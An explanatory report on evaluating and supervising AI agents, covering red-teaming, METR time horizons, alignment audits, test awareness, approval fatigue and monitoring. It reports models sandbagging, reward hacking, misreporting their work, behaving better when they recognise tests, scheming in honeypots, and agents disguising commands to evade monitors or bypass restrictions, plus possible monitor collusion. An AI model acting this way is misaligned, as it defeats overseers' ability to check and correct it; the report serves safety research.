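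An automated search that finds no weaknesses is weaker evidence of safety than its size suggests, because a million attempts may be variations on a few ideas that don't work. The evidence is weaker still if the developer trained the model against the same attacker. Only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model was trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks have easily beaten defenses that were reported to stop every attack. To test the search itself, a developer can first run it on a copy of the system with a known weakness. If the search misses that weakness, its failure to find others isn't reassuring.

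Different red teams can get different results on the same model. The four firms found no jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious finding. OpenAI's own red-teamers, who could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI has since added protections against them, but thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type. Its biological bounty, which began with a single model, now continues from one release to the next.

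## Evaluating capabilities and alignment

A red team needs only one success to show that a safeguard can fail. By contrast, an evaluation measures how well or how often a model does something under fixed conditions, so that people can compare models. A capability evaluation might have the model repair a large program, while an alignment evaluation might test whether it cheats when nobody seems to be checking.

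### The steps of an evaluation

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures capability as a time horizon. The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff produced these estimates as of mid-2026.

People first design the tasks. Each task must make sense to someone who has never seen the project it comes from, and a program must be able to score the result.

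METR then measures a human baseline, the time a skilled person takes. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the model. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which keeps one slow attempt from dominating. If three people succeed in 2, 2 and 16 hours, the ordinary average is 6.7 hours and the geometric mean is 4.

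Running the model is largely automatic. An engineer connects it to software that gives it tools, then fixes obvious problems on a small practice set. The model then attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take a day, but the software often breaks, and staff have to restart runs or repair tasks.

Language models and keyword searches scan transcripts and flag runs in which the tested model may have cheated, and staff who read transcripts flag others. Several people then check the flagged runs and correct the scores. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, most of it spent on setup, repairs and review.

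Models that read transcripts catch most cheating but can create a lot of work for human reviewers. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which GPT-5 caught 98 percent of reward hacking in agents' logs. There were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If a person needs half an hour for each flag, those 5,000 flags take 2,500 hours, of which 1,500 go to harmless runs. Models caught only 71 to 81 percent of sandbagging, deliberately doing badly on a test, and all of those cases were synthetic. Missed sandbagging is especially harmful in a capability evaluation because the low score looks like a lack of skill.

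Finally, someone has to interpret the results. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without writing harder tasks. METR instead relied on the trend in earlier models, a small amount of information from Anthropic, and weaknesses it saw in the transcripts, such as sometimes misreading nuanced instructions and focusing on the wrong measures of success. Scores alone would not have supported METR's conclusion that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

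Evaluators often have to make such judgments quickly. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, half the minimum that the EU's code suggests for most risks, and used five tasks to evaluate it. METR called its evaluation preliminary and did not try to determine whether the model was aligned.

### The cost of human baselines

The labor for a set of baselines is easy to calculate:

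baseline hours = tasks × hours per task × people per task.

If two people each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours, they work 3,200 hours, or 1.6 person-years, not counting the time to write the tasks. At $86 an hour, the average rate on Mercor's website, the baselines cost about $275,000. Failed attempts raise the cost because they don't give a completion time. If one attempt in three fails after the full 32 hours, getting two successes per task takes 4,800 hours.

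Longer tasks make this much worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the length of task that frontier models can complete. At that rate, tasks a year from now would need to be about ten times as long to be equally hard for the best models. Collecting 50 baselines would then take 32,000 hours, or 16 person-years.

Spending more money can't eliminate all of the delay, either. A person working 40 hours a week needs eight weeks for a 320-hour task. By then the models' time horizon would have grown by another 40 percent or so. Splitting the task among several people would give each of them a different and probably easier task.

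METR was already short of baselines before its latest update. According to a comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, two of its task collections took several researcher-years of effort, and the set was still incomplete. When METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took people eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

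### METR's November 2026 update

METR responded with a new suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the added tasks, which include some that would take people far longer than the old ones and more open-ended ones that a program cannot easily score. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the exponential trend continues.

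Faisal notes that the human times behind this result are mostly estimates. METR had previously used estimates only where it lacked a reliable baseline, and took them from experts or from the people who tested the task for faults. Estimating takes far less time than measuring. If an expert can estimate the length of a 40-hour task in one hour, estimating 50 such tasks takes 50 hours, while two full attempts at each take 4,000. But an expert can easily overlook a bug that would delay someone doing the task by two days.

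The more open-ended tasks bear directly on whether models can take over evaluation work. In one, models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff scored the proposals and judged none of them useful. But METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another task, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

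There were too few of these judgment tasks to measure how fast models are improving at them. Adding more would be expensive because qualified people must read each new model's proposals, whereas a program can score each new model on a coding task for almost nothing.

Other evidence suggests that the time horizon overstates what models do outside tests. OpenAI found that its models did worse on work its employees assigned than on METR's original suite. Faisal reports calculations by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. At an 80 percent success rate, Naam put the horizon on real work at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Real work depends on context that METR deliberately leaves out of its tasks, which probably explains part of the gap.

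### How much the estimated times matter

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on November 29, tested how errors in human completion times affect METR's results. METR's method treated each time as exact, even when it rested on a few attempts or when no one had finished the task. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final estimates.

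The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles every human time also doubles every model's horizon, so the growth from one model to the next stays the same. The horizons were less reliable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a reported horizon of 40 hours could then have a true horizon of 17 or 92 hours.

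METR averages only the times from successful attempts, but people who gave up would probably have needed longer than those who finished. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the human times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. Recent models would then have longer time horizons than METR reported, and progress would be faster than its trend line shows.

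The calculation method adds further uncertainty. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

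Estimated task times can still help a lot in judging whether AI progress is speeding up. They are less useful to a developer that has promised to add safeguards once a model reaches a fixed level of ability, because an error of a factor of 2.3 could change whether the model appears to have reached that level. The developer can use its scarce human baseline hours on tasks near that level and estimate times for the rest.

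### Choosing experiments better than experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) seems to contradict METR's finding about judgment. The study gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. The researchers compared it with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

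Both results can hold because the tasks require different kinds of judgment. In *TasteVal*, the researchers had already chosen the questions, and each experiment gave the model evidence about what to try next. Someone who designs an evaluation has to choose a danger worth measuring, and judge whether a model could pass by some irrelevant trick and whether the result would change anyone's decision. The model cannot run a quick experiment to find out whether METR's staff will want its proposal.

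The standards also differed. *TasteVal* compared the model with recruited experts, while METR asked whether its own staff could use the work. Because those staff know what earlier evaluations missed and what the organization needs next, a skilled outsider might also have failed to design something they wanted.

An evaluation team could use this difference to divide its work. To test whether a model hides its hacking skills, for example, people could decide what counts as hiding them, and a model could then choose which of a thousand possible runs to do first. However, *TasteVal* measured savings in computing power, and the savings in human hours could be much smaller if experts still have to check the model's conclusions.

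### AI agents as alignment auditors

Alignment auditors look for behavior that a model's developers did not intend and may not suspect. An auditor might ask the model for political advice, notice a slight preference for one country, and test whether the preference appears on other topics. Much of this work consists of long, unproductive conversations, which makes it attractive to delegate.

Researchers measure auditors' skill by planting a behavior in a model without telling the auditors what it is. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a planted objective. But a team that knows the answer cannot repeat the test, and few teams are available to recruit. Later that year, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents working on the same model, so that researchers could repeat the test as often as they liked.

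*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this from one model to 56. The researchers chose 14 behaviors, including flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior in an open model twice, once with example conversations and once with documents that described the behavior. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave four versions of each behavior.

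The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the target model and usually had one additional tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them matched the planted behavior. The agent audited each target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for 11,648 audits, more than any group of human experts could have done.

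| Added tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the target | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second model writes varied passages for the target to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The target writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The target continues an answer that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
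| Petri summaries | The agent reads summaries of conversations from a separate automatic auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool changes the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The agent's success rate depended heavily on the method used to plant the behavior. The average across tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest. In the hardest group, 9 of the 12 tools made the agent less successful than chatting alone, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real misaligned model would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a planted behavior may be easier to find than one that emerges during ordinary training.

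Some tools revealed useful evidence but still did not help the agent, often because it did not use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-completion tool, the agent never called it. When the agent could write the start of the target's answer, it often chose words that the target would probably have said anyway. The versions with a helper did better because the helper supplied many varied inputs, so the agent did not have to think of them.

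Other tools distracted the agent. With Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target about a third as often as it did alone, and in half of the runs where it read them, it pursued ideas taken from Petri. This helped with some behaviors and hurt with others. The agent recognized a model that agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a model that withheld information to protect animals in 37, down from 60. Honesty steering made targets admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false confessions.

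The agent also misinterpreted good evidence. One target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for ordinary flattery. A stronger model might well avoid some of these mistakes, so the success rates are a poor guide to what current frontier models could do. The tests would still be worth repeating with those models, because a tool that helps one auditor may distract another.

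Running more audits can help, but only with behaviors that the agent sometimes finds. In one group of models, the agent that could only chat found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, five runs would have about a 28 percent chance of finding it. Switching to the text-completion tool with a helper raised the success rate to 15 of 16 runs.

Extra runs also create work for people, because in a real audit nobody knows in advance which guesses are correct. Sixteen runs with ten guesses each produce up to 160 guesses to check, and at most a few may be correct. If an expert needs an hour for each one, checking them could take 160 hours for a single model. A developer could reduce this by having another agent merge duplicates and try to reproduce each behavior, but would then need to know how often that agent discards a real problem.

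### Errors in the tests themselves

The test suite also needs checking. If a task has a broken scoring program or an easy shortcut, every model's score on it may be wrong. Developers who use the same public benchmark will repeat the error.

Automatic scoring can miss faults that experts see. SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, uses tests to decide whether a model has fixed a problem in real software. In a March 2026 study included in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of such software reviewed solutions that had passed and would have rejected about half of them. A developer could have had the tests audited line by line and still missed this, because the tests only checked whether the code worked, and the maintainers cared about more than that.

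People can also miss what an automatic grader catches. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offered a chance to cheat. The model seemed very honest. peralice first skimmed the few runs that the grader had marked as cheating, relying on the model's own account of its work, and the grader seemed wrong. A closer reading showed that the grader was right and that Fable 5.2 had misrepresented the numbers its code used.

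These examples suggest giving experts and automatic checkers different jobs. A model can check every number in a report against the code, or try a thousand ways to get full marks without doing the task, while an expert can judge whether full marks show what the test is meant to measure. When the two disagree, a quick review by the expert is a poor way to decide which is right, particularly if the expert reads only the model's explanation.

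### Models that recognize a test

An agent can also search a benchmark for signs that it is a test. In November 2026, the METR researchers Girit, Hariharan and Shor had investigator agents explore 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment evaluations from capability evaluations, according to METR's summary of the work. Often the environment looks fake, or the model detects that the task is a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave.

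This is a serious problem for alignment evaluations, because a model may behave better when there are signs that someone is watching. peralice added one line to a honeypot, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single environment and calls it very tentative.

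Anthropic's own measurements also show that awareness of tests affects what its models do. In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an AI investigator examined the model's internal activity and a judge scored what it found. The judge concluded that in 43 percent of transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so readers cannot adjust the audit's other findings to account for this.

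Running more tests does not solve this. Suppose a model cheats 30 percent of the time in real work and 5 percent of the time when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80 percent of tests. The measured rate will be

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

With 10,000 automatic runs, a developer could measure how often a model cheats on tests to within about 0.6 percentage points, but the measured rate would still be a third of the true rate because the model cheats less when it recognizes a test. If the next version recognized every test, the measured rate would fall to 5 percent even if the model cheated just as often in real work.

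Automation can make the problem worse, because a program that generates thousands of scenarios may leave the same signs in all of them. The invented company names may sound alike, or every folder may contain only the files needed for the temptation. A model that learns one of these signs can recognize the whole set. An expert who builds a scenario from a real project avoids some of these signs, but takes much longer.

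Researchers are also trying to automate the creation of realistic tests. *AutoHoney*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a program that places honeypots inside real production software. The researchers used it in four codebases to test models they had given a conflicting goal. Even an arbitrary goal, such as promoting mechanical pencils, led to substantial scheming. Models that recognized the test usually schemed less, though some schemed anyway. Because the researchers supplied the goals, the results do not show how often models scheme unprompted.

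A developer can check how realistic its tests are by mixing their transcripts with records of real work and asking a checker model to tell them apart. If the checker can, the developer should remove the signs it used before counting good behavior as evidence of alignment. If it can't, the tests may still be recognizable, because the model under test may detect signs that the checker missed, or the checker may be sandbagging.

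## Supervising AI agents at work

A model that behaves well in tests may still do damage in real work, so people also supervise agents on the job. In the simplest setup, the agent pauses for a person's approval before each risky action, such as deleting files or sending data to an outside server. Many coding agents include this safeguard, but it protects the user only if someone reads the approval requests.

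### Approving actions one at a time

A developer may see hundreds of approval requests in a session, and some are nearly impossible to judge from the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. The way users handled approvals contributed to 105 of the 290 reported problems with agents and files that the paper examined. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking.

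After many such requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve. Researchers call this approval fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how it could make extra oversight harmful. An automatic guard scores each action for risk and escalates the riskier ones to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C requests. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20 percent:

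reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests so far − C)).

If C is 25, the reviewer catches half of dangerous actions by the 50th request and only one in five from the 65th onward.

Turan applied this curve to 125 agent actions that a real guard had scored. A dangerous action could get through if the guard failed to escalate it or a tired reviewer approved it. Escalating more actions reduced the guard's misses but tired the reviewer sooner, so the best policy escalated only some actions.

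| Capacity C | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. When C was 25, a guard that escalated 88 percent of routine actions let the malicious action through 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that escalated 26 percent of routine actions kept stopping the malicious action until about 100 harmless ones came before it.

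The result follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured, and the percentages would be different in a real office. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, whereas most real requests are harmless. The simulation is still a good reason to doubt that asking people about everything makes a company safer.

### How well people catch dangerous actions

Before changing the default settings of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic tested whether people reviewing the agent's requests would refuse a dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate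 was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers' attention declined, as in Turan's simulation, but they missed most dangerous commands even while they were fresh, so a lighter load alone would not have made them reliable. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was comparing people with an automatic check that it sells. But even if developers at work caught four times as large a share of dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss almost half.

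Claude Code's users look closely at some requests. They approve 97 percent of requests for single actions but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. A plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, which may make it easier to judge than a command.

People also did better when each request explained its consequences in plain words. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant. It took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading the user's private messages. People who decided on every action blocked 60 percent of those seven. Another group, who first set standing rules for categories such as spending money, blocked 40 percent. They had mostly chosen to be asked each time, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive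 actions the assistant asked about.

Sessions in Yan's study took about 11 minutes, too short to show how people perform over a working day. The study counted letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight as a failure to block, but some participants may have welcomed the extra help. Of those who decided on every action, 88 percent allowed the call.

Reviewing an agent's code carefully does not seem to make developers more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. This matters because an action, such as reading a password file, can do harm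 that never shows up in the code.

In the same survey, developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents reported less careful review: 70 percent often approved actions without a close look, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Only 20 percent of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.

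Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviews because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The paper warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit rather than growing trust. A tool that learned from these approvals when to stop asking could stop asking about actions that users had approved only out of habit or fatigue.

Finished work is also hard to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

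The time participants spent was a better sign of whether they had found the defect than their confidence was. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they found it and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time probably went to fixing it. Experience helped, but advanced programmers still fixed only 57 percent of the defects. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some also treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code.

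### Code review after output doubled

Laboratory studies last about an hour, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

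The company reached the target in the tenth month. Because the workforce also grew, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their level in early 2025. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50 percent. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

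These percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end. Based on He and colleagues' figures, the number with human comments rose from about 39 to 65, so reviewers were doing more real reviewing. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

The code did not get visibly worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of follow-up fixes. Perhaps the automated reviewers did the job well, or much of the earlier human review had added little. But developers reverse a change only when they notice something wrong with it, so a subtle security hole could go unrecorded for years. The results are reassuring about ordinary bugs but much less so about flaws that an agent deliberately hides.

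AI research may be following the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined public code from 224 organizations. Another person formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. For contributors the paper classes as fleet operators, the rate had fallen from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Public code is only a proxy for what happens inside the companies.

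### Automatic checks before and after an action

Developers can let a model make most of these decisions. Claude Code now does this by default for many users, with a classifier that checks risky actions before they run and allows or blocks each one. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during a session.

Missteps in real work are harder to catch than planted commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17 percent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For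 example, a request to "clean up" a code change does not give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of real missteps. A slower second stage then rechecked every flagged action. This cut false alarms to 0.4 percent, but it also cleared some dangerous actions, which raised the miss rate to 17 percent.

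Checking single actions can also miss harm that builds up over a long task. Monitors that read the whole transcript have more evidence. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of them, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents usually ignored it. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, which would have left a monitor plenty of time to catch it.

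In 31 percent of the runs, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. A monitor therefore needs the power to stop an agent, or access to a person who can do so quickly. It would probably also find fewer errors than Wang and colleagues' annotator, which studied runs already known to have failed.

### OpenAI's monitor and the objection to it

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. A monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its strongest models at the time, read everything an agent saw and did, including its reasoning. It covered 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic. Over five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of transcripts and sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. OpenAI aimed to get more serious cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

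The monitor found agents that had disguised commands to get around monitoring, called other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had found no sabotage or scheming in real use.

One objection is that the company uses a model to monitor similar models. If the monitored model began to scheme, the monitor might collude with it by not reporting it. The account agreed that OpenAI should look for and measure such collusion, but held that the strongest models were the best main monitors for now. Most of the misbehavior OpenAI had seen came from models focusing too much on completing the task, or appearing to complete it. The company also ran several monitors on each transcript, including older models.

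That reply is persuasive for overeager agents, which have no evident reason to protect one another. It is weaker for scheming agents, because the evidence that agents aren't scheming comes mostly from the monitors, and a monitor that concealed scheming by other AI models would also report none. Using older models as monitors helps if they judge independently, but models from the same company may miss the same problems.

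OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported on their own. This is a weak test, since employees report only what they notice. Anthropic says that outside testers have found attacks that its classifier missed, so a company should not assume that its monitor would catch an agent trying to evade it.

### The people behind a monitor

OpenAI did not publish an exact number of transcripts, so suppose there were 30 million. A full-time employee works about 833 hours in five months. If each transcript takes 10 minutes to read, reading them all would take 5 million hours, or about 6,000 full-time employees for those five months. If each of the 1,000 alerts takes an hour to handle, handling them all would require about 1.2 employees.

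The second figure depends heavily on how readily the monitor raises an alert. A false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, like the one Anthropic measured for single actions, would produce 120,000 false alerts from 30 million transcripts. Reviewing them at an hour each would occupy 144 people. To send people only 1,000 alerts, the monitor would have to flag about one transcript in 30,000. A company can always get down to 1,000 by raising the alert threshold, but the monitor will then miss more real problems.

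The alerts do not show how much the monitor missed. To find out, people have to read a random sample of the transcripts that it passed as harmless. If a share p of these contain a missed case, the chance of finding none in n transcripts is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. As with hours of red-teaming, readers who find nothing in n transcripts can therefore be 95 percent confident that

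rate of missed cases < 3 / n.

To show that the rate of missed cases is below 1 in 100,000, people must read 300,000 random transcripts without finding one. That takes 50,000 hours, or about 60 people for five months. Even then, as many as 300 missed cases could remain among the 30 million transcripts. One person could read 5,000 transcripts in the same five months, and if they found no missed cases, up to 18,000 could remain.

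| Task | Items | Time per item | People for five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every transcript | 30 million | 10 minutes | 6,000 |
| Show that missed cases are rarer than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 minutes | 60 |
| Show that missed cases are rarer than about 1 in 1,700 | 5,000 | 10 minutes | 1 |
| Handle the alerts | 1,000 | 1 hour | 1.2 |

The 3/n rule assumes that readers recognize every harmful transcript. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed only about 40 percent of hidden defects. If readers caught 40 percent of harmful transcripts, they would need to read 750,000 transcripts to support the same claim, which would take 150 people.

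A developer can use its readers better by having them concentrate on the agents that could do the most damage. Suppose 300,000 of the transcripts come from agents with access to model parameters or security systems. Six people could read 30,000 of these in five months. If they found nothing, that group would probably contain at most about 30 missed cases. The sample would not show how many cases were missed in the other 29.7 million transcripts, but a missed case there might do much less harm.

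### Keeping the load within limits

Oversight can also be matched to the risk of each action. In auto mode, Claude Code can freely read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project because the developer can review and undo the edits. Riskier actions, such as running shell commands or contacting outside services, go to the classifier. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends explicitly deciding what oversight to require for each type of action, including payments, deletions and messages to other people. High-impact actions would generally need a preview or explicit approval.

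A company should write down its tiers, because reviewers may disagree about what is risky. Turan had a model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one rated 45 safe. These reviewers were simulated, but real colleagues could easily differ as much.

Tiers also fail if users can switch them off for convenience. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking. Auto mode ignores such rules. It cannot prevent every excess, because an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user wanted, as developers told the researchers behind *Let the Agent Do It?*

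Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its own experiment suggests that this review should not be another pop-up after 50 others. Reviewers would have a better chance of catching problems in a separate session, with a plan, a list of effects and a way to undo them. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already do some of this work before the task begins, by setting limits and planning with the agent.

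A load limit caps how many requests one person handles before taking a break or handing over to someone else. Suppose agents send 500 requests a day and each reviewer stays attentive for 25. The company needs 20 reviewers, or its agents have to send fewer requests. The right limit is unknown. Turan's figure of 25 is an assumption, and difficult requests take more attention than simple ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognize their own fatigue, and protecting the skills they need. A security engineer who only approves an agent's work may slowly lose the ability to judge it.

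Companies can measure where to set the limit by planting test cases, which are items they already know are harmful. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80 percent, give or take 11 points. Comparing results from early and late in a shift shows when attention begins to drop. The planted items have to be as subtle as real ones, or the estimated catch rate will be too high. The software must also block a planted command from running if the reviewer approves it.

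Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert, but perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had included a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task without errors came in between. Feedback may have a more lasting effect. After participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent, though practice may explain part of the gain.

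None of these measures helps for long if agents keep producing alerts faster than people can handle them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines several dangers, including oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene. Suppose 60 alerts arrive each hour and the team can handle 40. After eight hours, 160 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait four hours for a reviewer, by which time an agent copying secret files may have finished.

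The company can prevent this by slowing the agents when the queue grows. It could, for instance, pause new tasks whenever more than an hour's worth of alerts is waiting. In the example, cutting the agents' work by a third would bring alerts down to the 40 an hour the team can handle. A risky action should stay blocked until someone reviews it, however long the queue is. Claude Code has a small version of this rule. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to return to asking a person.

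Slowing agents costs money, and managers will be tempted to raise the alert threshold instead. The company that He and colleagues studied had an output target, and nothing in their account suggests that it slowed the work when review fell behind. The rule is more likely to stay in force as a deadline approaches if the person who can relax it is not also responsible for meeting the deadline.

### What the law requires

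The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarizes it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and intervene in, override or reverse its actions. They must also stay alert to their tendency to rely too much on the system. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

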